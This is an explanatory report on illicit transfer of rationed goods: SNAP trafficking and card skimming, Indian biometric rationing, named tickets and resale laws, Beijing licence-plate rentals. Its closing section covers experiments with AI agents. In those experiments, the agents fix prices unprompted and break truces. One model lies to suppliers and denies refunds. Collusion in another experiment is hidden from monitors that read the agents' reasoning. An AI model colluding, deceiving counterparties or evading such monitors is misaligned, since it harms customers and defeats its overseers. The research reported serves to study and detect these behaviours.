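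Reweighting corrects for investigating too many convenience stores, but not for choosing the most suspicious ones. That choice probably biases the estimates upward. But investigators have trouble catching shops that buy benefits only from people they know, which biases the estimates downward. Wilson calls these purchases network trafficking, and they resemble the wartime deals between butchers and their regular customers.

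Little evidence supports the assumption of 90 per cent. GAO traced it to conversations with investigators in the 1990s, who disagreed about the true share but thought 90 per cent was too high. If the true share for small shops in 2015–17 was 45 per cent, the estimated national rate falls from 2.0 cents to about 1.0.

GAO also examined the USDA's own tests of the 2012–14 estimate, which showed that a different sample of shops could have put trafficking anywhere from $960 million to $4.7 billion a year, or about 1.3 to 6.5 cents per dollar. A random sample of shops would remove much of this uncertainty, but the USDA estimated that it would cost between $11.5 million and $38 million, compared with about $67,000 for the 2012–14 report, and decided against it. The estimates therefore show that trafficking is a small part of the programme, but they are too uncertain to show whether it doubled after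 2008.

### What electronic cards changed

Anyone who held a paper coupon could spend it, so coupons could change hands several times before reaching a shop. Spending benefits now requires the card and its PIN, and Macaluso thinks transfers outside shops have become much harder and rarer. Cards also leave a record of every purchase. As states were adopting the cards, GAO noted that these records make trafficking easier to identify and document. The USDA can now expel a shop based on its transaction records, without sending an investigator.

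Nearly all benefits were on paper in 1993. As electronic cards replaced paper, that share fell to an average of 69 per cent in 1996–98 and 20 per cent in 1999–2002. Trafficking fell too, but the programme was also shrinking and recipients were doing more of their shopping at supermarkets. Macaluso attributes 57 per cent of the fall in dollars trafficked to the shrinking programme and 20 per cent to the shift to supermarkets, which leaves 23 per cent for cards and everything else.

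But the size of the programme should not affect the rate. The shift to supermarkets alone would have cut the rate from 3.8 cents to about 3.3. Cards could explain some or all of the further fall to 2.5 cents. They could perhaps also explain part of the later fall to 1.0, although the change of method makes that comparison unreliable. Macaluso found that the available data did not allow a direct test.

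With cards in use nationwide, the estimated rate then rose from 1.0 to 2.0 cents. Wilson points out that convenience stores grew from 38 to 49 per cent of authorised shops over the same years, but this comparison covers only four periods. The changing mix of shops can't explain the whole rise, because the share of convenience stores that offended also rose slightly, from 19.4 per cent in 2012–14 to 20.9 per cent in 2015–17. Better detection may account for some of the increase.

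Cards could not have ended trafficking because, as in wartime rationing, the weak point is the retailer. The card in a trafficked sale is genuine, the customer enters the right PIN, and the shop is authorized to charge it. The only false part of the record is the claim that the customer received food. Officials have to infer the fraud from other evidence, such as a small shop reporting far more sales than similar shops nearby.

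Cards also don't stop customers from using benefits to buy things other than groceries. Haskins, a critic of the programme quoted by Fortune (2025), describes customers who do this by persuading a shop assistant to ring up the wrong item. Haskins and the head of a fraud-prevention company both believe that fraud costs far more than the USDA's figure of $9 billion, which must itself include much more than trafficking. The fraud by recipients that states managed to prove in the 2023 fiscal year came to only $68 million, or 0.06 per cent of benefits, according to Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025).

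### Enforcement and penalties

The USDA polices shops, and the states police recipients. A shop that traffics in benefits normally loses its authorisation permanently. In limited cases, a shop that had an effective programme to prevent violations can pay a fine instead.

Around 2001 the USDA made between 4,100 and 5,300 undercover investigations a year among some 152,000 shops, so the average shop had roughly a 3 per cent chance of being investigated each year. A shop that traffics $10,000 of benefits a month and makes an extra $25 on every $100, as in the table above, gains $30,000 a year. If its chance of being caught is 3 per cent a year, the penalty must be worth $1 million to deter it. The chance is higher for a shop that looks suspicious. Losing all future SNAP customers is a heavy penalty for a real grocer, but a much lighter one for a shop that sells hardly any food.

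The USDA has tried to keep such shops out. In 2018 it clarified rules that generally require a shop to stock at least 36 staple food items, up from 12. Staff also have to check whether an expelled owner is behind a new application.

Fines have been hard to collect. Between 1993 and 1998 the USDA and the courts imposed about $78 million in penalties and interest on shop owners, mostly for trafficking, but collected $11.5 million, according to GAO's *Food Assistance*. In 2008 Congress allowed the USDA to impose stronger penalties. The USDA proposed a rule to implement them in 2012 but never finalised it. In July 2025 it was preparing a new proposal, which officials expected to be delayed until December 2026.

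The USDA has stepped up its undercover work. In September 2026 it announced that hundreds of investigations in New York City had led to action against 170 shops (The Gilmer Mirror, *USDA’s Operation SNAP Back Hits the Five Boroughs*, 2026). By comparison, Wilson's estimate implies that about 40,000 shops across the country were trafficking in 2015–17.

In another 2018 report, GAO analysed a year of card records from three states and found that about 2 per cent of households had made purchases that might indicate trafficking. Recipients who sell their benefits may have to repay them and may lose their place in the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*.

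### Theft from cardholders

Much of the recent news about SNAP fraud concerns a different crime, in which the cardholder is the victim. USDA (2024) defines benefit theft as taking control of an account electronically without the household's knowledge. Thieves fit a hidden reader to a shop's payment terminal, collect card numbers and PINs, and write the numbers onto blank cards. This is easy because most SNAP cards still store their data on a magnetic stripe, which the department's inspector general describes as highly vulnerable to copying (USDA OIG, 2026).

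Thieves took $470 million in food benefits from more than 990,000 households in 2025, about $475 each, according to *Scammers Are Stealing Millions From Food Stamp Recipients* (Hager, 2026). The figures come from Propel, which makes an app for recipients, because the government had stopped tracking these thefts. In 2022, four people used 25 copied cards at a San Diego shop to buy 3,960 cans of Red Bull and 720 of another energy drink. The account holders lived as far away as New York and Florida. Congress paid to replace benefits stolen between October 2022 and 20 December 2024, but later victims cannot recover their losses, according to Spotlight on Poverty.

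In October 2026 the USDA proposed requiring states to issue more secure chip cards. Fewer than a third of states had switched or begun to switch by then, according to NPR's *Trump administration pushes for food assistance card upgrade to fight fraud* (2026). The USDA expects the cards to prevent at least $1.5 billion of theft over ten years, according to EconoTimes' *USDA Proposes Chip Cards for SNAP to Curb Benefit Theft* (2026). That averages $150 million a year, about a third of the losses in 2025.

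A chip makes a card hard to copy, which protects the holder from thieves but doesn't stop a holder from taking the genuine card to a dishonest shop.

### Fingerprints in Jharkhand

A stricter check would confirm that the person at the till is the cardholder. India has tried this in its Public Distribution System, which supplies subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. The government began requiring a fingerprint match against Aadhaar, the national identity database, in the state of Jharkhand. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*.

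Most of the leakage studied came from dealers. The government sent each shop enough grain for its registered households, and a dealer could give them less than their due and sell the rest. In the first stage of the reform, the researchers arranged for the state to introduce the fingerprint check earlier in some sub-districts, chosen at random, than in others. The check on its own did not measurably reduce leakage, but households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received about 10 per cent less grain.

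A fingerprint check confirms who came to the shop but not how much grain they took home, so a dealer can record a sale of ten kilograms and hand over eight.

In the second stage, the state used the new sales records to calculate how much grain each dealer should have left, and reduced the next delivery accordingly. This works like the flowback of ration coupons. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount of grain that households received. Dealers who had already sold the missing stock had less to hand out, so their customers bore some of the shortage. The state did not randomise this stage, so the evidence for its effects is weaker.

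Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point over the whole reform. The economist Jean Drèze and co-authors call the outcome "pain without gain" and consider the researchers' summary misleading. They think the second stage was too short-lived to change that verdict. The researchers, Muralidharan and colleagues, defend their interpretation. The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight to give the second stage, since the reform imposed costs in its randomised first stage without measurably reducing leakage.

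Biometric checks need not exclude so many people. In their overview of this research, Muralidharan and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in Andhra Pradesh that used biometric smartcards to pay pensioners and workers on a public employment programme. It reduced leakage without reducing access. Their first recommendation to governments is to build in safeguards.

The same trade-off would arise if SNAP required fingerprints. Suppose the check halved trafficking, from 2 cents per dollar of benefits to 1. If it also kept more than 1 per cent of benefits from eligible people, it would prevent more food purchases than it restored. Wrongful rejection also leaves people worse off than trafficking does, because someone who sells $100 of benefits gets $50 in cash, while someone wrongly rejected gets nothing.

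### What happens after the till

Suppose a recipient buys $100 of groceries at a supermarket with food benefits and sells them to a neighbour for $60. The card is genuine, the fingerprint would match, the food is eligible and the shop is honest, but the neighbour ends up with the food. US law treats this as trafficking if the recipient bought the food intending to resell it for cash, and a neighbour who knowingly buys such food is also trafficking. The definition also covers using benefits to buy bottled drinks, pouring them away and returning the bottles for the deposit.

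The official estimates leave out these sales because they count only deals between a recipient and a shop. Macaluso argues that such deals set an upper limit on trafficking, since only an authorised shop can turn benefits into money from the government. That is true of sales of the benefits themselves, but not of food that someone buys honestly and resells, or of a shopkeeper who uses a customer's card to stock up at a supermarket. The near-zero rate at supermarkets may therefore miss some misuse of benefits.

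Someone who resells food has to find a buyer, carry the goods and accept a discount, and perishable food loses value quickly. Thieves with copied cards face the same problems, which may be why the group in San Diego chose canned drinks. An AI agent that passes on the answer to a query faces almost none of these problems.

Some recipients are too ill or frail to shop, so food programmes, including SNAP, let a household authorise another person to use its benefits. A till that accepted only the holder's fingerprint would stop these recipients from using their benefits. But if the till accepts a proxy, the shop cannot tell whether that person will deliver the food or keep it.

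## Do named tickets and personal licences stay with the person named?

An organiser who checks everyone at the door controls who benefits from a ticket as well as who holds it, because a concert, unlike groceries, can't be resold after the buyer leaves with it. It is harder to control who benefits from a Beijing car licence plate, because the holder uses it for years and the city seldom sees who is driving.

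### How organisers tie a ticket to a person

The simplest way to tie a ticket to a person is to print their name on it, which staff compare with an identity document at the door. Everyone who wants to go to Glastonbury, the English music festival, must first register with a photo. The festival prints the photo on the ticket, which makes the ticket of little use to a stranger, and nobody can change the name later. People who can't go may return their tickets before a deadline for a refund, less a fee, and the festival sells the returned tickets to other registered people.

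The check at the gate works only if there is no other way in. In 2000 so many people got into Glastonbury without tickets that the organisers held no festival the next year and built a much stronger fence for 2002.

Many concerts are less strict and record only the name of the person who made the booking. Someone who books four tickets can sell three to strangers outside and walk in with them. The staff have no reason to object, because the name on the booking matches the buyer's ID.

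Checking everyone's documents also takes time. Suppose 20,000 people enter an arena through 40 lanes. If scanning a ticket takes 3 seconds, everyone is inside after 25 minutes. If checking a document adds 10 seconds per person, entry takes an hour and 48 minutes, unless the arena opens more lanes or checks only some of the audience.

Locking tickets to a phone is quicker, because staff only have to scan the screen. But the scan identifies only the phone or the account, so a seller can lend the phone or share the password. Ticketing companies make the barcode change every few seconds so that screenshots soon stop working. The phone and the scanner each calculate the current code from the time and a secret number. However, anyone who extracts the secret number can produce valid codes on another device. In a lawsuit in California, the ticketing company AXS accused resellers of selling supposedly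 non-transferable tickets this way.

### Who loses when the door stays shut

Organisers sometimes turn people away. In 2016 theatre staff refused entry to some people with resold tickets for the play *Harry Potter and the Cursed Child*. ArtsJournal's *bots and ticket prices and supply and demand* (2016) mentions the case. In 2018 the promoters of Ed Sheeran's British stadium tour cancelled more than 10,000 tickets that had appeared on resale sites.

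By the time staff check a ticket at the door, the seller usually has the buyer's money, so refusing entry deters the seller only by making buyers less willing to pay. Suppose a ticket costs £50 and a fan who missed the sale would pay £200 to be sure of getting in. If staff turn away one resale buyer in five, the fan will still pay up to £160. The seller's profit disappears only when the chance of refusal reaches 75 per cent, or 58 per cent if a fan who is refused also wastes £60 on travel. Checking everyone therefore removes the profit, but occasional checks leave most of it.

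A refund from the resale site would weaken the deterrent further, because the fan would then risk only the journey and the evening.

### Japan's resale law

Since June 2019, it has been a crime in Japan to resell certain tickets as a business for more than the original price without the organiser's consent, or to buy them for that purpose. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, a fine of one million yen, or both.

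The law protects a ticket only if it states that paid resale without consent is prohibited and specifies the date, the place and either the seat or the person entitled to enter. The seller must also have confirmed the buyer's name and contact details. Organisers are supposed to try to check identities at the door and to give people an approved way to resell.

A fan may still give a ticket away or sell it for what it cost. Someone who resells at a profit once may escape punishment, because prosecutors have to show that the person was reselling as a business. The fine alone would not deter a large operator. Someone who makes 20,000 yen on each of 100 tickets gains two million yen, twice the maximum fine, so they would come out ahead even if they were certain to be caught, unless the court also took away the proceeds or sent them to prison.

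### Why cheap tickets invite resale

Reselling a ticket is profitable when somebody will pay more than its original price. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, the economist Eric Budish describes a $50 ticket that resells for $200. The original seller gives up $150, which often goes to a reseller. Budish thinks artists charge less than $200 partly because the higher price might damage their long relationship with fans.

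Even a promoter that wants to charge late buyers more may have trouble doing so. *Some Economics of Ticket Resale* (Courty, 2003) explains why by comparing event tickets with airline tickets. Some customers plan months ahead, while others decide late and would pay more. An airline can hold back seats and charge late customers a higher fare, because a passenger who booked early can't sell them a ticket with the wrong name on it. A promoter that held back unnamed tickets would have to compete with brokers who had bought at the early price. Non-transferable tickets thus help airlines charge people different prices, although Glastonbury uses them to keep the price the same for everyone.

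Resale moves tickets to people who value them more, but it also encourages rent-seeking, which is effort spent on capturing value that already exists. If a ticket costs $50 and resells for $200, a reseller can spend up to $150 on software, extra accounts or time in a queue to get one without losing money, though none of this creates another seat.

Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, estimated both effects with data on sales and resales of tickets for major rock concerts. In their model, fans and brokers consider the expected resale price when deciding whether to buy at the original price. They found that resale increased allocative efficiency, the total value that people place on the seats they end up with, by 5 per cent on average. Extra rent-seeking and the costs of resale offset a third of that, leaving a net gain of about 3.3 per cent.

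This is a modest gain, and the calculation measures value by what people would pay. Moving a seat from a poor fan who would pay $80 to a rich one who would pay $200 counts as an improvement of $120, even if the poor fan wanted to go just as much. A designer who gives agents equal shares for fairness would have the same objection to judging a ban by the total gain from trade. The concerts took place in 2004, according to an earlier version of the research, *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (2007). Ticket-buying software has improved since then, so the losses from rent-seeking may have changed.

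Charging the market price would remove the reason to resell. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, found that Ticketmaster's auctions of some of the best seats nearly eliminated the average profit a broker could make and roughly doubled what performers earned from those seats. But the auctions gave the seats to whoever would pay most, which artists who sell cheap tickets are trying to avoid.

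### Should fans be free to resell?

People who defend free resale argue that fans whose plans change should be able to recover the cost of their tickets. Resale also gives people who missed the original sale another chance to buy. Wong and Woods (2025) report in *The economic role of reseller bots in the ticket market* that some economists think even the software that buys tickets in bulk serves a function. Resale sites add that they compete with Ticketmaster, which handles a large share of original ticket sales.

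Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, rejects this case, arguing that brokers buy tickets in bulk as soon as they go on sale and contribute nothing to the event. He calculates that their mark-ups, together with excessive service charges, add more than $11 billion a year to the price of live events in the United States. He considers resale above face value an unfair practice under existing law, and argues that fans don't need brokers to sell tickets they can't use.

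The two sides disagree more about who should get the difference between £50 and £200 than about the fan who falls ill. An official exchange at face value lets that fan recover the cost. It doesn't help someone who would pay £200 and has no other way to get in. Whether that is a fault depends on why the organiser chose a low price.

CultureCase (2025), a site that summarises research on the arts, describes Courty's later comparison of a resale ban, an open resale market and a central ticket exchange. A ban may stop brokers but leaves some seats empty. Fans return tickets to the exchange, which offers them by lottery to people who missed the sale, and the organiser keeps a record of every owner. *How to Get Rid of Ticket Bots?* proposes that artists declare in advance whether their tickets are returnable at face value or freely resellable, and that the government enforce whichever they choose.

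The lottery makes side payments much harder. If a seller can choose the buyer, the two can agree on a public price of £50 and another £150 in cash. If the exchange chooses at random among 10,000 fans, a buyer who has paid the seller £150 has one chance in 10,000 of getting that ticket. First come, first served would not work as well, because the seller could tell the buyer when to look.

### Price caps and ticket limits in late 2026

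On 1 December 2026 the British government promised to bring a bill to Parliament within weeks to cap ticket resale prices, according to DCMS's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (2026), a press release from the culture ministry. Nobody could resell a ticket for more than its original price plus unavoidable fees, or resell more tickets than the original seller allowed one person to buy. Resale sites, including social media companies, would have to enforce the rules and could be fined up to 10 per cent of their global turnover.

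The bill would leave fans free to transfer tickets and limit only what they may receive in return, so side payments are the obvious way round it. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the resale of live events tickets* (2025) discusses one form, in which a resale site charges buyers a high fee and shares it with the professional sellers who supply its tickets. The bill would cap those fees too. Of the 391 people and organisations that answered a question on the level of the price cap, 55 per cent wanted no mark-up. Some opponents warned that price controls could push sales into channels where buyers have less protection.

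The resale company viagogo complains that the bill would strengthen Ticketmaster and ignore original sales, which by viagogo's estimate make up 94 per cent of ticket purchases (Clark, 2026, *UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Resale Price Cap*). Clark also notes that ministers had promised in September to let a parliamentary committee examine a draft first. Viagogo and Ticketmaster both have a commercial interest. Ticketmaster supports a cap for the whole industry and has capped its own British resale at face value since 2018.

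The United States has no federal cap. A 2016 law bans using software to get around ticket limits, and in October 2026 the Justice Department sued a broker, Reps and Company, over more than 18 million tickets. The government alleges that the broker used thousands of accounts to evade the limits and made $120 million, according to WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026). A per-account limit does little if one buyer can open many accounts. In September, a judge had also ruled that Ticketmaster must face a Federal Trade Commission lawsuit alleging that the company helped professional resellers and profited from them (Houghton, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, 2026).

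Congress was still considering the TICKET Act in early December. *NIVA and Broad Coalition Urge Congress to Reject TICKET Act* (Houghton, 2026) reports that independent venues oppose the bill, which they think leaves a loophole for speculative tickets, those a seller advertises before having them. Washington, DC has gone further and passed a law that caps mark-ups at 10 per cent from January 2027. Resale companies have sued to stop it, according to TechSpot's *Ticket resale giants sue Washington DC over new law* (2026).

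### Renting a licence plate in Beijing

In 2011 Beijing began to ration new car licence plates by lottery, to reduce traffic and pollution. At first about one applicant in ten won a plate. By 2014 the city had cut the annual number of plates to 150,000, and the odds had fallen to one in 150, according to Shen and Takada, in *New car plate restrictions fuel Beijing black market*. Buying, selling or renting a plate was illegal, but the price reached $33,000, almost double that of China's best-selling car. Later there were more than 3,000 applicants for every petrol-car plate, according to Zuo, in *Drivers in Beijing get fake married for a licence plate*.

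Someone who wanted a car could pay a winner of the plate lottery, buy the car in the winner's name and drive it away. The official record still correctly listed the winner as the registered holder of both the plate and the car. A camera could read the plate but not show whether the driver had rented it. Even stopping the car would prove little, because people may lend their cars to friends and relatives.

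Each side had to trust the other for years. The driver had paid for a car that on paper belonged to the holder, who could try to take it back. Officials would contact the holder about the driver's fines and accidents. Neither could expect a court to enforce an illegal contract.

Some people avoided these risks by getting married. Beijing let spouses transfer plates to each other, so a buyer could marry a holder, take over the plate and then divorce. Sixth Tone's *Beijing Residents Seek Shotgun Weddings to Obtain License Plates* describes online vendors who arranged such marriages for a fee. Strangers could therefore sell plates through an exemption meant for families, and this time the record showed a lawful transfer.

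### Estimating the illegal trade from the cars

The economists Daljord, Pouliot, Hu and Xiao collected many news reports of the trade, which VoxChina says took place on dedicated websites. They could not count the deals directly, so they looked at which cars people bought.

Because a lottery chooses winners at random, the mix of cars sold should be much the same as before the lottery if all the winners kept their plates, although fewer cars would be sold. If some winners sold their plates to richer people, the mix should shift towards expensive cars. The shares below are invented to show the calculation.

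| Price of car | Before the lottery | After it, with no trade | After it, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 20% | 32% |

The change from the second column of figures to the third means that at least 12 plates in every 100 must have moved from buyers of cheap cars to buyers of expensive ones. With price bands like these, the minimum is half the sum of the absolute changes, or ½(12 + 0 + 12) = 12. The economists made the same calculation for the whole range of prices, ignoring small differences that could be due to chance.

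Some of the shift would have happened anyway, as incomes rose and manufacturers changed their models. To allow for this, they compared Beijing with Tianjin, a nearby city that did not yet ration plates. If Tianjin's mix had shifted by 2 points over the same period, the estimate in the example would fall to 10 per cent.

They concluded that holders illegally traded at least 11 per cent of Beijing's new plates. The figure is a minimum because many trades don't change the mix of cars, such as when a winner who would have bought a cheap car sells the plate to someone who also buys one. The method does detect rentals, because the person who pays for the car chooses it, even if the papers are in someone else's name. A designer could look for similar shifts in the kind of work an agent does.

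The estimate assumes that lottery winners resemble the people who would have bought cars without rationing, that they chose the same cars they would have chosen then, and that Beijing's mix of cars would otherwise have changed as Tianjin's did. The first two assumptions may not hold. Richer families may have entered more relatives in the lottery, and a family that could get only one plate may have bought one good car instead of two cheap ones. Either would shift sales towards more expensive cars without any illegal trade, so the true share could be below 11 per cent if these effects were large.

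The economists also estimated that transaction costs took up between 61 and 82 per cent of the gains from the trades that took place. If a deal would have gained the two sides $10,000 in a legal market, they would have kept only $1,800 to $3,900. These costs plausibly include finding a partner, paying a middleman and accepting the risk of fraud. The ban therefore acted rather like a heavy tax: it probably prevented many less valuable trades, while the people who wanted a car most still found a plate.

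Other cities gave residents who were willing to pay less reason to buy a plate from a lottery winner, because the city sold some plates itself. According to VoxChina, Guangzhou, Tianjin, Hangzhou and Shenzhen came to use both an auction and a lottery.

### One guarded door and years of driving

A concert ticket is used once, at the door, so the organiser needs to check the holder's identity only once. At Glastonbury, a ticket can be used only if the person in its photograph turns up. In Beijing, a plate holder could stay at home for years while someone else drove the car. The closest equivalent to a ticket check would be to identify the driver on every journey, and the city would also have to ban people from lending their cars.

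The evidence for this difference is uneven. Nobody has measured leakage at a strictly checked event the way the economists measured it in Beijing, and a licence plate worth $33,000 gives people far more reason to cheat than a ticket worth £200. The benefit of a concert is also unusually hard to pass on, because a person has to be there to get it.

An AI agent's allowance resembles both named tickets and personal licences in some ways. A computing service can check an agent's credential at every request, much more easily than Beijing could stop every car, but the agent can still make requests for another agent's benefit.

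## Do AI agents collude in markets without being told to?

People who sold coupons, food benefits or licence plates had to find a partner, agree on terms and trust each other to keep to them. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can do the same by letting them run competing businesses in simulated markets. The agents could all earn more by keeping prices high together, and in most of the experiments nobody told them so. Like a forbidden trade between A and B, price fixing needs a side contract that no official body will enforce, although it doesn't move a resource from one agent to another.

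### Prices above the competitive level

Much of this research follows a 2024 experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. They told each agent to maximise its profit and gave it a notepad for its plans. The GPT-4 agents came to charge more than competing firms would be expected to, without any explicit deal, while weaker models had trouble doing so.

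Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, ran a similar test on a small, freely available model derived from DeepSeek-R1. It reasons in writing before it answers, and it needed no notepad. Two agents sold rival products that cost $1 a unit to supply, and each set its price 300 times. If each had chosen the best price given the other's, both would have charged about $1.47 and earned 22.3 a round. A monopolist that owned both products would have charged about $1.93 and earned 33.8 on each. Riemer and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits rise from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

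profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The agents began near the competitive price. Over 20 runs, those told only to maximise profit earned an average of 27.4 per round, a profit gain of 0.44 (5.1/11.5).

Riemer and colleagues hold that firms can earn more than the competitive profit only by colluding, but two agents will also do so if both charge too much by mistake. In this market, each agent forgoes little profit by making that mistake. If both charge $1.67, the average in these runs, an agent that cut its price to $1.56 would raise its own profit by only about 4 per cent, although its rival's would fall by about 20 per cent. A small model could easily fail to find so small a gain. The result shows that prices drift upwards when such agents set them, which is bad for customers, but it is weak evidence that the agents had anything like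 an agreement.

The researchers then tried to stop it. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Instruction or change | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Maximise profit, and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 ± 0.10 |
| Maximise profit; your behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Maximise profit; your thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
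| Maximise profit, but avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 ± 0.35 |
| Maximise profit, with fines from a "warden" | $1.64 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |

Telling the agents to avoid collusion lowered their profits but raised prices. Riemer and colleagues think the longer instructions made the model less rational, and found that GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, followed such instructions better. The warden was another copy of the model, and its fines were usually a few per cent of profits. The gain from high prices was about 18 per cent of what the agents earned, so such small fines could not have deterred them even if the warden had caught every case.

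In a further test, the researchers altered the model's internal activity while it reasoned, which raised the profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78. Another model read the agents' written reasoning and put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. Seven models also judged the reasoning, and none detected the change. An agent's reasoning can therefore look the same whether it competes or charges close to the monopoly price. However, the researchers produced this effect artificially, and some larger models have been quite open about colluding.

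### With and without messages

Agreements are easier to recognise when agents can talk. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pricing game in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale prices each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

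Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic regards this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it. In the textbook version of the game, identical competing firms also end up charging the same price, at or just above cost. Whether the agents colluded depends on how far above cost they matched, and Anthropic doesn't report the price, the number of games or which models played.

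Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. This may help them match prices without communicating, but it can also break an agreement. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all of them lose if everyone does. The agents could communicate, but they all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

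### Taking turns at trades

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* examines in more detail what agents offer each other. In its games, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. They submitted prices without seeing each other's, and a matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint of their two prices. Everyone could send messages, but the instructions didn't suggest what to use them for and allowed agents to stay silent.

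Some sellers divided the sales among themselves. One GPT-4o agent suggested to another that one of them ask 70 and the other 71, so that the lower ask would win the round, and that they swap prices in the next. Auction theory predicts this kind of turn-taking when bidders can't pay each other.

In some games, agents could not message others in the same role, so several sellers made deals with buyers instead of arranging prices among themselves. One seller, running on Claude Opus 4, agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64 so that they would trade at 52, and it confirmed the scheme six times. If a designer blocks the channel between A and B, the agents might similarly work through whoever they can still reach.

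OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each game out of ten for evidence of illegal coordination. The share of games that scored seven or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36 per cent and DeepSeek R1 at 71 per cent. These figures probably overstate successful collusion, because some of the highest scores went to sellers for repeatedly urging others to keep prices up, which they could do even if no one complied. The models also date from 2025, and o3 was one of the traders.

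### A year of vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has published the longest series of results. *Vending-Bench 2* describes its basic test, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in that version. Newer models have behaved very differently from one another.

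| Andon's test | Models | Arena games | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel; Opus 4.8 accepted invitations; GPT-5.5 never did |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

Five games are too few to compare models reliably, so Andon Labs ran more. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. The extra emails gave it more chances to collude, but they don't fully explain the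 difference, because its emails were also more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8's to attempt coordination.

The September results are the clearest sign that capable agents don't inevitably collude when left to pursue profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The model's predecessor had joined cartels in all six of its games two months earlier. At least for Opus 5.5, the thirty refusals are much stronger evidence than four games without a cartel, because a group that colluded in a quarter of its games would still get through four without one about 32 per cent of the time.

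Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices, but it still lied to suppliers about what others charged and denied customers refunds. Its refusal may therefore be quite specific to price fixing, which is a well-known crime. A rule against using one agent's credits for another's work is much less familiar, and these results don't show whether Opus 5.5 would respect it.

### Fourteen broken truces

In the July games, the three agents sold drinks on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one episode in which all three paid $1.50 a bottle and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

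Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest option, so each agent had a strong incentive to undercut the others. If all of them charged $2.15, each would make 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. An agent that charged $2.14 would make 64 cents a bottle on nearly all of the sales, almost tripling its profit until the others responded.

Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch article, reports that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but said it would not report Sol to the management, because undercutting was competition, not fraud. Opus 5 then lowered its own price to $2.14, and Sol complained to the management, asking it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Sol was asking the management to enforce a side contract that Sol had broken first. The management answered every message with the same noncommittal reply and never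 intervened.

Over the six games, Andon counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi. The counts don't show which model was least trustworthy, because an agent that makes more truces has more to break.

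The agreements broke down more often than the theory of repeated dealings predicts. Suppose that one breach ends all cooperation and leaves everyone selling at cost. An agent that keeps to the $2.15 floor earns a third of 65 cents per bottle sold at the location every day, while one that breaks it earns 64 cents per bottle for one day. Keeping the agreement is more profitable if a day's delay reduces the value of profit by less than about a third. Agents that trade every day for a year should easily meet that condition, except near the end.

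The goal Andon sets may explain the difference. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for the Claude Mythos Preview model, quotes an Arena prompt that tells agents they are competing and threatens the less profitable ones with shutdown. An agent that cares only about finishing ahead gains nothing from a price floor that raises everyone's profit equally, but it can gain from breaking the agreement even if all three agents then earn less. A and B don't have to beat each other, so their side contracts would probably be less fragile than the Arena results suggest.

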